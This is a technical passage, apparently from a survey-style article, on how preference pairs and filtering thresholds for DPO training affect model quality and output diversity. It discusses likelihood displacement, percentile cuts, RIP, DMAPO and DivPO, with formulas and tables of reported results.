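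$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Pukdee and colleagues' formula supplies the ratio for the case in which the best and worst answers come from separate pools of N. Combining the two, the optimal log-ratios of an answer at the 75th percentile and one at the median differ by

$$\frac{N-1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx \frac{1.1\,(N-1)}{\beta}$$

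At β = 0.01, the value Xiao and colleagues used for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this is about 440 for five candidates and 22,000 for 200. The total log-probability of a page-long answer is typically a few hundred below zero. No training run comes close to such an optimum, and theirs used a low learning rate. But a larger N puts the optimum further from the reference model, and early stopping, rather than β, then limits how far the model moves.

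Best-versus-worst pairs from 200 candidates might therefore do better with a different β or learning rate. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) derives a link between more decisive labels and a larger effective β, but Xiao and colleagues list one β and one learning rate per model for all the pairings. A fairer comparison would tune both for each pairing, which would take much more compute.

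### When the chosen answer loses probability

In the earlier sky example, the log-probability of the chosen answer rose by 2 and that of the rejected one fell by 5. If they had fallen by 3 and 10, the DPO loss would be the same, because the difference between the two changes is still 7. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for when the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls as the loss goes down. The experiments in *DPO-Shift* (2025) showed it on held-out test data as well as during training.

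When training lowers the probability of one answer, the probability of others rises. Razin and colleagues trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. The shift can also be harmless, as when probability moves from "Yes" to "yes".

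Razin and colleagues trace displacement to pairs that look too much alike to the model. Their measure uses hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model represents the text so far. With H(y) as the sum of these over an answer, the similarity score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H(y_w), H(y_l)\rangle - \lVert H(y_w)\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the two answers' representations point in the same direction. Removing the pairs with the highest scores largely prevented the loss of refusals. But displacement doesn't easily explain the Sweet Spot results. The best and worst of 200 answers should be less alike than almost any other pair, so if displacement were the cause, best-versus-worst pairs should be among the safest.

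A better explanation is what *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the squeezing effect, in which training against the rejected answer can also make the chosen one less likely. The effect is strongest when the rejected answer was already improbable. Suppose the next word has three options: a common one at 70%, the chosen one at 29.9% and the rejected one at 0.1%. One gradient step, of size 1 on the model's raw scores, targets only the rejected word, but it raises the common word to 77.7% and lowers the chosen one to 22.2%. If the rejected word starts at 30% instead, with the other two in the same proportion, the same step raises the chosen word slightly, from 21% to 21.4%.

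In DPO, the upward push on the chosen answer cancels this side effect up to and including the first word where the two answers differ. After that word, the answers no longer share the same preceding text, so the cancellation fails. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore weakens the push against a rejected answer only once that answer has become very improbable, since many other rejected answers remain informative. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also read images, links the effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model can already easily tell apart from the chosen ones.

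The worst of 200 candidates is plausibly an easy negative. Pace and colleagues found that selected answers became less likely under the generator as the number of candidates grew. DPO then lowers the probability of the rejected answer further. Xiao and colleagues report losses and win rates but not the probabilities of the chosen answers, so squeezing remains a hypothesis about their results.

A defective answer is sometimes the right one to reject. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small models that read text from images, describes a preference dataset that deliberately kept degenerate outputs as rejected examples, because training was meant to stop the model from producing them. A chat model that rarely produces such outputs has less to gain from these pairs.

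### Chosen quality against score gap

A wider gap usually comes with a better chosen answer, so a simple comparison of wide and narrow pairs can't show which of the two helps. Pan and colleagues separated them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on prompts with answers from several sources, sorted by a reward model into five tiers from best to worst. Their results on UltraFeedback prompts, as length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, were:

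| Chosen tier | Rejected tier | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the rejected tier moved the result by 3 points, while changing the chosen tier moved it by nearly 11. In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues held the gap roughly constant and raised the quality of the chosen answers, which added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Keeping the chosen answers the same and widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4. The two changes weren't the same size, but the difference remains when both are measured per point of reward-model score. Each extra point in the chosen answer's score came with 2.3 to 4.0 points of win rate, and each extra point of gap came with 0.3 to 0.9.

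Pairing the best answer with the worst gave the best results in Pan and colleagues' experiment. This is compatible with the Sweet Spot results, because the experiment used five tiers and Xiao and colleagues also did well when they rejected the worst of five answers. Neither experiment supports rejecting answers that score much lower. Both found that a better chosen answer helps as long as the rejected one is reasonable. Pan and colleagues' claim that rejected answers matter little holds only within the range they tested. In the 400-candidate runs, moving the rejected answer from two standard deviations below the mean reward to two above it cut the win rate from 49.1% to 28.4%, even though the chosen answers stayed the same.

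Their data also differ from those in a self-training loop because the answers mostly came from other models, so the chosen ones could contain things the trained model had yet to learn. In one experiment, the chosen answers stayed fixed and the model generated the rejected ones during training. DPO then scored 37.6%, against 35.8% for imitating the chosen answers alone. A model choosing among its own candidates has no better model to imitate, so the contrast between good and bad answers may matter more. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) offers some support for this. Training against rejected answers had no clear effect of its own on familiar types of data, but it did shape results on unfamiliar types later in training.

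### Which pairs are worth labelling

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) studied which pairs are worth labelling when the annotation budget is limited. They took a Llama-3-8B model that had already had one stage of DPO and sampled eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts. Before labelling any pairs, they computed the difference between the two answers' log-ratios for every possible pair. This margin measures how strongly the generator, rather than the scorer, already separates the two answers.

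Training on the pairs with the smallest margins produced the best models, followed by random pairs and then the pairs with the largest margins. The generator's ranking matched the labels on 61% to 63% of the large-margin pairs but 54% to 55% of the small-margin ones, so the small-margin labels gave it more new information.

Put together with the case for wide score gaps, this suggests looking for pairs that the scorer separates clearly and the generator doesn't. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) defends wide gaps on the ground that they give a cleaner training signal. That is reasonable, but a clean signal is of little use once the generator has stopped getting the pair wrong. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) combines the two considerations and picks the pair with the largest value of

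$$\sigma(-\text{margin}) \times \text{score gap}$$

A pair with a score gap of 6 and a margin of 3 gets 0.28, while one with a gap of 2 and a margin of 0 gets 1.0. In a first round, when the generator and the reference model are identical, all true margins are 0 and the formula would return the best and worst answers. The method therefore uses an estimated margin.

It is unclear how much such refinements help with current models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared selection rules for online DPO at a fixed labelling budget and found that they had little advantage over choosing pairs at random.

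### Why a reward model can gain from 64 candidates

West-of-N was still improving with 64 candidates, while the DPO-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct had declined with 60. The two results are compatible because overconfidence affects a reward model and a generator differently. A reward model that picks the best of several answers only has to rank them correctly. If training on extreme pairs inflates the difference between two scores from 2 to 20, the same answer still wins. In DPO, the difference in scores is a difference in log-probabilities, so the same inflation changes what the generator writes. Displacement doesn't affect the reward model's choice either, since subtracting 5 from both scores keeps their order, but lowering both log-probabilities by 5 moves the generator towards answers outside the pair.

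Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that developers regularize reward models, which keeps scores finite even when the labels are certain. When reinforcement learning then trains a generator on those scores, the penalty for moving away from the reference model still has some effect. DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

The experiments also differ in that West-of-N mixed in human pairs and used much shorter answers. Neither group ran a direct test, which would train both a reward model and a DPO generator on the same pairs at each N.

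## What a percentile threshold selects

Developers often set cut-offs by rank, such as the top and bottom 25%, to avoid the most extreme answers. The same percentile threshold selects different training data depending on whether they rank one prompt's candidates, all the responses in a dataset or the finished pairs.

### Six rules and ten candidates

Suppose the generator from the sky example also answers the prompt "Write a short poem about rain", and the scorer finds all five poems weak. With invented scores for the poems, the ten candidates are:

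| Prompt | Candidates, from highest to lowest score |
|---|---|
| Sky question | C 8, A 7, E 6, B 5, D 2 |
| Rain poem | F 4.0, G 3.5, H 3.4, I 3.2, J 3.0 |

The next table applies six rules to them. When a rule selects groups of answers, each chosen answer forms a pair with every rejected answer to the same prompt.

| Rule | Sky question | Rain poem |
|---|---|---|
| Top 40% against bottom 40% of each prompt's candidates | C and A over B and D | F and G over I and J |
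| Top quarter against bottom quarter of each prompt's score range | C and A over D | F over I and J |
| Best-versus-worst pairs, keeping the half with the wider score gaps | C over D | none |
| Top 40% against bottom 40% of all ten responses | C, A, E and B over D | none |
| Middle 60% of each prompt's candidates, then best against worst | A over B | G over I |
| Fixed scores: at least 7 against at most 4 | C and A over D | none |

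A percentile cut within each prompt always selects the same number of answers. A band measured as a share of the score range isn't a percentile, and the number of answers it selects depends on how the scores are spread. If D had scored 0 instead of 2, the sky question's range would grow from 6 points to 8, and E would join the chosen group with its own score unchanged. With 64 normally distributed scores, the top quarter of the range holds about 12% of the answers.

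The rule based on score gaps ranks pairs, so it keeps or drops whole prompts, as Pace and colleagues' confidence filter for West-of-N did. If all ten responses are pooled, B becomes a chosen answer because its score of 5 is good compared with the poems' scores, even though B is the second-worst answer to its own question. Under the fixed scores, all five poems count as bad. DPO needs a good poem to pair with a bad one, so the poem prompt drops out.

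### What a cut does to the scores

Suppose the scores in a large pool follow a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the mean, and a developer keeps the top share p. Let z be the cut-off, so that a share p of the scores lies above it. The retained scores then have

$$\text{mean } \lambda = \frac{\varphi(z)}{p}, \qquad \text{variance } v = 1 + z\lambda - \lambda^2$$

where φ(z) is again the height of the bell curve at z.

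| Share kept | Cut-off (z) | Mean of the kept scores | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 1.27 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.75 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 0.10 |

Discarding the lower half removes nearly two thirds of the variance. Tightening the cut from the top 25% to the top 10% discards three fifths of the remaining data and raises the mean by about half a standard deviation. The gain is smaller in small pools: the best of ten candidates is a "top 10%", but it averages only 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

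A cut affects other attributes of the answers only as far as they go along with the score. If an attribute has correlation ρ with the score and the two are jointly normal, its mean moves by ρλ and its remaining variance is

$$1 - \rho^2(1 - v)$$

In the earlier example of a length-biased scorer, the score has a correlation of 0.89 with quality and 0.45 with length. Keeping the top 10% of outputs raises quality by 1.57 standard deviations and length by 0.78, and leaves 34% of the variance in quality and 83% of the variance in length. Keeping the top 25% raises quality by 1.14 and length by 0.57. The length gain is half the quality gain in both cases, so a stricter cut, like a larger number of candidates, doesn't change length's share of the signal.

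An attribute uncorrelated with the score, perhaps British or American spelling, keeps all its variance. This holds when the attribute and the score are jointly normal, but not always otherwise. If a scorer penalizes both very short and very long answers, length can be uncorrelated with the score and still lose most of its variance, because the threshold removes the shortest and longest answers.

### Pooling different kinds of prompt

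Scorers often rate some kinds of request higher than others. Suppose half the prompts are factual questions, whose answers score +1 on average, and half ask for poems, which score −1 on average, with scores normally distributed with a variance of 1 in each group. The cut-off for the top 10% of the pool is then 1.85. About 19.8% of the factual answers exceed it but only 0.2% of the poems, so factual answers make up 99% of the selection. By symmetry, poems make up 99% of the bottom 10%.

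Such a pool is nearly useless for preference pairs, which need a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. With ten candidates per prompt, only about 2% of prompts would have an answer in both groups. For training on good answers alone, the pooled cut yields plenty of data, but almost all of it is factual. A top-10% cut within each prompt would take one answer from every prompt, so half the data would be factual.

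A common remedy is to standardize scores before pooling them, by subtracting the mean of a smaller group and dividing by its standard deviation. Doing this within each prompt removes the advantage of the easier type, but it also exaggerates trivial differences. In the table of ten candidates, the weak poem F would get +1.72 and the good sky answer C only +1.17, because the other poems' scores were close together.

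*Data-DPO* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead standardizes within training batches, and it selects examples for imitation rather than preference pairs. It measures how much one training step on a batch lowers the model's loss on each example, standardizes these reductions, and trains a small scorer to predict which examples gain most. It then selects examples by the sum of the scorer's rating, an outside quality score and a bonus for being unlike those already selected. Without the bonus, nothing in the pooled ranking would stop one kind of example from filling the quota. On one of the paper's two datasets, training on the selected 10% gave 102.6% of the performance obtained from the full data, against 95.3% for a random 10%.

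### Floors and minimum gaps

A cut within a prompt always selects a "best" answer, even if its score is low. Here it would select poem F, which scored only 4 out of 10, and the generator would be trained to write more like it. The poems are also nearly tied, and with the noisy scorer from the earlier example, a gap of half a standard deviation gives the wrong label 36% of the time.

Requiring a minimum score gap between the chosen and rejected answers removes near-ties, and requiring a minimum score for the chosen answer removes prompts on which every candidate failed. Liu and colleagues used both filters for LLM-jp-4. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also discards pairs with a low-quality chosen answer during training. Pan and colleagues' experiments support setting a minimum score, since their weakest models were trained on the lowest-rated chosen answers.

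A relative rule can also select no answers if it compares them with a separate group. In *RISE-RL* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method, the model writes some answers unaided and others with hints about the grading criteria. Training uses a hinted answer only if its reward exceeds the average reward of the unaided answers to the same prompt. Without this filter, Qwen3-4B's average score on two science benchmarks fell from 63.1 to 60.4.

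Fixed floors have two disadvantages. They bring back the problem of pooling, since a floor at +1 in the two-type example passes half of the factual answers and 2% of the poems. They also loosen as the generator improves. A floor that passes 10% of answers in the first round passes 39% once the average has risen by one standard deviation. A percentile threshold still passes 10%, so it keeps rejecting the other 90% even when nearly all the answers are good.

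Requiring a large score gap discards useful pairs as well as mislabelled ones. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) scores answers against a list of requirements for each prompt. The researchers compared filtering pairs by the difference in overall score with filtering by the difference on a single requirement. The choice of filter hardly mattered when they discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs. When they discarded the 90% with the smallest differences, performance dropped sharply on both benchmarks. They conclude that some harder pairs are worth keeping. That is plausible, but the drop may also reflect training on only a tenth of the data.

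### RIP: filtering prompts by the rejected answer

The percentile filter with the most striking results keeps prompts with narrow score gaps. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, assume that a vague or nonsensical prompt produces erratic answers, some of them very bad. They therefore treat a low-scored or short rejected answer, or a wide score gap, as a sign of a bad prompt. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), drops such prompts.

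RIP started with 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM scored them. The best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers in a preference pair. RIP kept a prompt if its rejected answer had a score and length above the medians for all prompts, and the score gap between its two answers was below the median. This left 4,538 prompts, or 23%. Three independent cuts at the median would pass 12.5%, so the criteria partly overlap.

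| Data for DPO | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| Best against worst, no filter | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Best against the 25th percentile, no filter | 20,000 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Best against worst, cuts on rejected score and length | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Best against worst, all three cuts | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

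The two cuts on the rejected answer account for nearly all of the improvement, and the cut on the gap adds less than a point on each benchmark. Replacing the worst answer with one at the 25th percentile of the same prompt's candidates produced part of the gain on Arena Hard and WildBench but none on AlpacaEval 2. On that test, at least, removing prompts mattered more than choosing a higher-ranked rejected answer. The method also worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose Arena Hard score rose from 70.5 without the filter to 82.9 with it.

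Setting a minimum score for the chosen answer helped much less than setting one for the rejected answer. With unfiltered data, the trained model's answers to validation prompts had an average ArmoRM score of 0.1831. Keeping the half of the prompts with the highest-scored chosen answers raised this to 0.1839, while keeping the half with the highest-scored rejected answers raised it to 0.1857. The best of 64 answers is presumably decent on almost any prompt, so a minimum score removes few bad chosen answers. Pan and colleagues found a large effect of chosen-answer quality because they varied it far more.

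Because RIP ranks raw scores and lengths across prompts, it also changes the mix of topics. GPT-4 classed 12% of the original prompts as unsafe, and the filter removed all of them, since the rejected answers to such prompts tend to be short and low-scored. This may help on general benchmarks, but it also removes examples of when to refuse from the preference stage. The filter must also remove most prompts that call for a one-line answer, because the minimum length for a rejected answer was 1,878.

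RIP also turns a percentile into a fixed threshold. Yu and colleagues set the cut-offs at the medians for the WildChat prompts and reused the same numbers on other sets, where they were no longer the medians. The two cuts on the rejected answer kept 34% of the WildChat prompts, 81% of a set that the model had written itself, and 94% of a set that it had written from examples that had already passed RIP.

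The preference for narrow gaps can be reconciled with the minimum gaps used elsewhere, because the two rules address different faults. A minimum gap guards against wrong labels, which are common with four candidates and a coarse judge but rare between the best and worst of 64. With 64 candidates, a very wide gap is more likely to come from a broken answer or a bad prompt. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), which improves the instructions instead of discarding them, also explains the preference for narrow gaps through the DPO loss, in which a pair keeps more of its weight during training when the rejected answer is better and so harder to tell from the chosen one.

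### The central 95% in P²-DPO

A central band drops pairs at both extremes. *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train models that answer questions about images. No scorer rates the answers. In one of its two types of pair, the model writes the chosen answer with an enlarged view of the relevant part of the image and the rejected answer with that part erased. Some of these labels will be wrong, because a better view doesn't always give a better answer.

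The first rule calculates a margin for each pair, the reference model's log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. It keeps pairs between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of this margin, which ran from −0.174 to 0.208. Margins this small are presumably per-token averages. A second rule removes pairs in which either answer is very improbable under the model. Together the rules kept 5,446 of 5,733 pairs. The 287 removed are exactly the 5% outside the band, so the second rule can have removed almost no additional pairs.

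To check the filter, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-Max to compare the answers with good and bad answers written by people. This check marked 510 pairs as invalid, either because the chosen answer was closer to the bad human answer or because it was worse than the rejected one. The filter had removed 287 pairs, of which 236 (82%) were invalid, compared with 9% of all pairs. That is quite precise, which is surprising for a rule that uses only the model's own probabilities. But the filter missed more than half of the invalid pairs, and about 5% of the remaining data was invalid. The main ablation experiments all kept the filter, so they don't show how much it contributed to the trained model.

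### DMAPO's agreement gate

Fixed thresholds can be far stricter than any of these percentiles. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), Yao, Li and colleagues describe DMAPO, which keeps an answer only when its ratings are all high or all low. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote four answers to each of 13,559 prompts, 54,236 in total. Three copies of Qwen3-8B rated each answer from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and subtracted up to 0.15 from all three ratings. An answer counted as desirable if every rating was at least 7 and as undesirable if every rating was at most 4. In both cases, the variance among the ratings also had to be below 2.5.

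This left 951 desirable and 920 undesirable answers, or 3.45% of the candidates. Yao and colleagues trained on them with KTO, a loss that takes single answers labelled good or bad and so doesn't need pairs. Their main results for Mistral were:

| Training data and method | Examples | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 7.41 | 52.7% |
| DPO on existing UltraFeedback pairs | 10,000 | 7.08 | 54.9% |
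| ORPO, another preference loss, on existing pairs | 10,000 | 7.42 | 54.3% |
| KTO on randomly selected candidates | 1,871 | 7.10 | 52.8% |
| KTO on the top candidates for helpfulness alone | 1,871 | 7.18 | 53.2% |
| KTO on candidates that passed the gate | 1,871 | 7.50 | 57.3% |

MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, graded here by GPT-4o, and IFEval uses rules to check whether a model follows explicit instructions. The IFEval gain is more convincing because no language model does the grading. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o judged the DMAPO model against a SimPO-trained model on 200 prompts from another source. It preferred the DMAPO model on 50.5% of prompts and the SimPO model on 26.5%, a difference well outside sampling error.

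The evidence for this threshold is weaker. Accepting about 5% of the candidates gave an MT-Bench score of 7.25 and accepting about 1% gave 7.18, both below the untrained model's score. Removing the flaw check increased the number of examples from 1,871 to 2,043, and the score fell to 7.24. Yet replacing the Qwen raters with another model changed at least a quarter of the selected examples, and the score stayed at 7.45 or higher. It is unclear why the smaller change in the examples affected the score more than the larger one.

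The results for the flaw check's maximum penalty are also odd. If the raters give whole numbers, as in the published examples, even the smallest penalty lowers a score of 7 below the floor, so raising the maximum from 0.05 to 0.15 shouldn't change which answers pass. Yet the reported score rises from 7.37 to 7.50, so noise between runs may be larger than the stated 0.05.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gate accepted a similar share, 3.41%, but most of the benefit disappeared. MT-Bench went from 7.85 to 7.80 and IFEval from 58.5% to 59.2%, the same as ordinary DPO. Mistral's score on MT-Bench's mathematics questions fell from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness rating penalized long derivations, which is a risk whenever an answer must meet a separate minimum on every attribute. The method also took 13.8 GPU-hours, nearly all of them used to write and rate answers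 that the gate mostly discarded, while DPO on existing data took 2.0.

Such strict thresholds leave even less data for preference pairs. Only 614 of the 13,559 prompts had both a desirable and an undesirable answer, and these gave 742 pairs. After DPO on those pairs, the model scored 7.35 on MT-Bench, higher than after DPO on 10,000 existing pairs but slightly lower than before training.

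## How filtering changes the diversity of data and outputs

When a filter discards 97% of a model's answers, the remaining answers can be almost as varied as a random sample, but a generator trained on such data still becomes much more repetitive.

"Diversity" can mean three things here. Prompt coverage is the range of requests in the training set. Answer variety is how much the selected answers differ from each other. Output variety is how much the trained generator's repeated answers to the same prompt differ. A severe loss of output variety is called diversity collapse. A filter changes prompt coverage and answer variety directly, but it affects output variety only through training.

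### Measures of diversity

| Measure | What it computes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unique items | The number of different names, words or answers, often divided by the sample size | How evenly they occur. The share also falls as the sample grows. |
| Distinct-2 | The share of two-word sequences that are different from each other | Meaning. Long texts also score lower, because common phrases recur. |
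| Self-BLEU | The average overlap in short word sequences between each text and the others (higher means more alike) | Paraphrases, which look different but mean the same |
| Embedding clusters | The number of groups represented, after a model has turned each text into a list of numbers and an algorithm has grouped similar lists | How many texts each group holds, and how varied they are |
| Embedding distance | The average distance between those lists of numbers, over all pairs of texts | Whether the difference is a good alternative or a mistake |
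| Entropy | How evenly probability is spread over the possible answers | Meaning, since every rewording counts as a new answer |

For answers with probabilities p_i, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

and exp(H) is the effective number of answers, meaning the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. Suppose a model invents 100 characters. If it uses ten names ten times each, the effective number is 10. If it uses one name 91 times and nine others once each, the effective number is 1.6, even though a count of unique names gives 10 in both cases. The Vendi score is an effective number based on embeddings, so several rewordings of one answer count as little more than one.

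Measures of diversity in wording and in meaning can move in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the open model Olmo 3 7B before and after its developers trained it to reason and follow instructions. After training, its responses to story prompts were more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. A length-corrected count of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

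### A strict filter can leave the data varied

Yao and colleagues measured the variety of the 3.45% of answers that passed DMAPO's agreement gate, and compared them with a random set of the same size:

| Set | Answers | Clusters represented | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 54,236 | 200 of 200 | 0.842 | 0.382 | 219 |
| Random selection | 1,871 | 187 of 200 | 0.827 | 0.401 | 213 |
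| Passed the gate | 1,871 | 184 of 200 | 0.811 | 0.414 | 201 |

Shrinking the dataset removed 13 of the 200 clusters, and the gate removed only three more, leaving 184. The missing clusters must be small, because a random draw of 1,871 answers from 200 equal clusters would almost certainly reach all of them. A cluster counts as represented if a single answer survives, so the mix of answers could have changed greatly even though 184 clusters remain.

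Prompt coverage fell further. The 1,871 answers came from at most 1,257 prompts, because 614 prompts supplied both a desirable and an undesirable answer. A random draw of 1,871 answers would cover about 1,780 prompts.

All these figures describe the training data, and most of its variety comes from differences between prompts. A dataset with one approved answer to each of a thousand different questions would look diverse on every measure in the table, but it would train the generator to answer each question in only one way.

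### Why training narrows the outputs

Under the penalty for leaving the reference model, the optimal generator multiplies that model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β). For two answers a and b to the same prompt, this gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Small differences in reward therefore cause large changes in the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies this ratio by 2.7, an advantage of 0.5 by 148, and an advantage of 1 by about 22,000.

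In this example, the reference model is equally likely to write any of ten poems, whose rewards are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9:

| β | Probability of the best poem | Effective number of poems |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 15% | 9.6 |
| 0.1 | 63% | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 1.0 |

In DPO, r is the reward implied by which answers win and lose. This reward differs greatly between answers when each pair contains the best and worst of many candidates. Real training stops well before the optimum, so the example exaggerates the size of the change. A larger β would preserve more variety but limit what the generator learns.

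Answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio. If the reference model names a character Astrid ten times as often as Ingrid, and the scorer rates both names equally, the optimal generator still uses Astrid ten times as often. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that without the penalty for departing from the reference model, the generator may not keep even this ratio. A generator that always gives one of several equally good answers earns as much reward as one that uses them all.

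### DivPO: choosing unusual good answers

Lanchantin and colleagues' method, DivPO, keeps the ordinary DPO loss and changes only which answers form the pair.

1. The generator writes N candidates and a reward model scores them.
2. Candidates near the top of the score range form a high band, and candidates near the bottom form a low band. The width of each band, ρ, is a share of the whole score range.
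3. The most unusual answer in the high band becomes the chosen answer.
4. The most common answer in the low band becomes the rejected answer.

In the sky example, with ρ at 25%, A replaces C as the chosen answer if A is the more unusual explanation, and D is still rejected. With ρ at 0, the method picks the best and worst answers as usual, and at 50% it considers every candidate. An answer can count as unusual if the generator gives it a low probability, its words are rare among the candidates, or a larger language model picks it out.

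The first test asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before training, the model used the name Astrid in more than 10% of its outputs, and raising the sampling temperature (the randomness of its word choices) sharply reduced quality. The reward was 1 for a correctly formatted answer and 0 otherwise. All valid answers therefore tied, and DivPO paired the most unusual valid answer with the most common one, without score bands. Lanchantin and colleagues also added pairs of valid and invalid answers to maintain the format. Ordinary DPO used only valid-invalid pairs.

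The experiments tested both methods offline, with all pairs made before training, and online, with the current generator writing new candidates at every step. The table gives the number of different values as a share of the valid outputs from 10,000 attempts. The DivPO rows use the word-frequency criterion.

| Training | First names | Cities | Occupations | Average | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
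| None | 30.5% | 13.8% | 27.9% | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO, offline | 23.0% | 10.4% | 27.9% | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DPO, online | 11.6% | 3.2% | 10.8% | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| DivPO, offline | 49.7% | 27.9% | 57.5% | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| DivPO, online | 52.0% | 45.4% | 65.0% | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The paper's headline figure of "45.6% more diverse" is the difference in percentage points between the online DivPO and online DPO averages. The DivPO average is more than six times the DPO average.

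Offline DPO may not have narrowed the outputs. The share of unique items tends to be higher in a smaller sample, and fewer than half of the untrained model's outputs were valid. Converting the shares to counts gives about 1,390 different first names for the untrained model and about 2,280 for the offline DPO model. Online DPO did narrow the outputs, since that model produced only about 1,160 different first names from more than twice as many valid outputs as the untrained model.

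Diversity collapsed in online training even though every valid answer had the same reward. The formula for the optimum would have left the valid answers' relative probabilities unchanged, so the training process itself must have narrowed the range of answers. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute the greater loss online to feedback, because as the generator's answers become less varied, so does the data it trains on. That is plausible, but the online DPO model had trained for 400 steps and the offline one for 50. When they trained the model to imitate valid answers, for 400 steps online and 500 offline, average diversity was almost the same (17.1% and 17.4%). Longer training may therefore explain part of the difference for DPO.

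### The story task and the width of the band

In the second test, the model had to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on 5,000 titles, with 100 candidates per title scored by ArmoRM. They sampled 16 lists for each of 1,000 new titles, which gives at most 80 different words per title. For these results, they used the generator's own probabilities to decide which answers were unusual.

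| Pairs | Different words per title | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 47.8 | – |
| Best against worst | 31.1 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 26.2 | 87.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 39.7% |

Ordinary DPO trained on 5,000 different titles, but its lists for new titles still lost a third of their distinct words. Imitating only the highest-scored list reduced the number further, to 22.8. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model used 31 different words across 16 lists, and "witness" appeared in 11 of them. DivPO with a 30% band used 58 different words, none more than five times, and its lists had the same average score.

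A wider band gives more variety but lower quality. With a 30% band, DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than ordinary DPO and its average score was only 6.4% lower, but its win rate was nearly 16 points lower. The paper's claim of similar win rates fits the 10% band much better, where the gain in distinct words was only about 10%. A 1% band should give nearly the same pairs as matching the best output with the worst, yet the two runs differed by five words, so differences of that size may be noise.

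The added variety carried over to longer text. Lanchantin and colleagues gave the word lists to the untrained model, which wrote a one-paragraph story from each. Each set of sixteen stories contained an average of 708 different words with the DPO lists and 814 with the DivPO lists at 30%, though the DivPO stories again scored slightly lower. No model was trained to write stories, so this tests the lists only as prompts.

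### The length confound

Many diversity measures favour short texts because longer ones repeat common words. Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues found in *Diverse, not Short* (2025) that selecting for diversity can therefore teach a generator to write shorter texts. They built their own version of DivPO for five-sentence stories that had to include three given words. The chosen answer was the one with the highest entropy in the top quarter by ArmoRM score, and the rejected answer was the one with the lowest entropy in the bottom quarter. They then kept the 3,000 pairs with the largest entropy difference.

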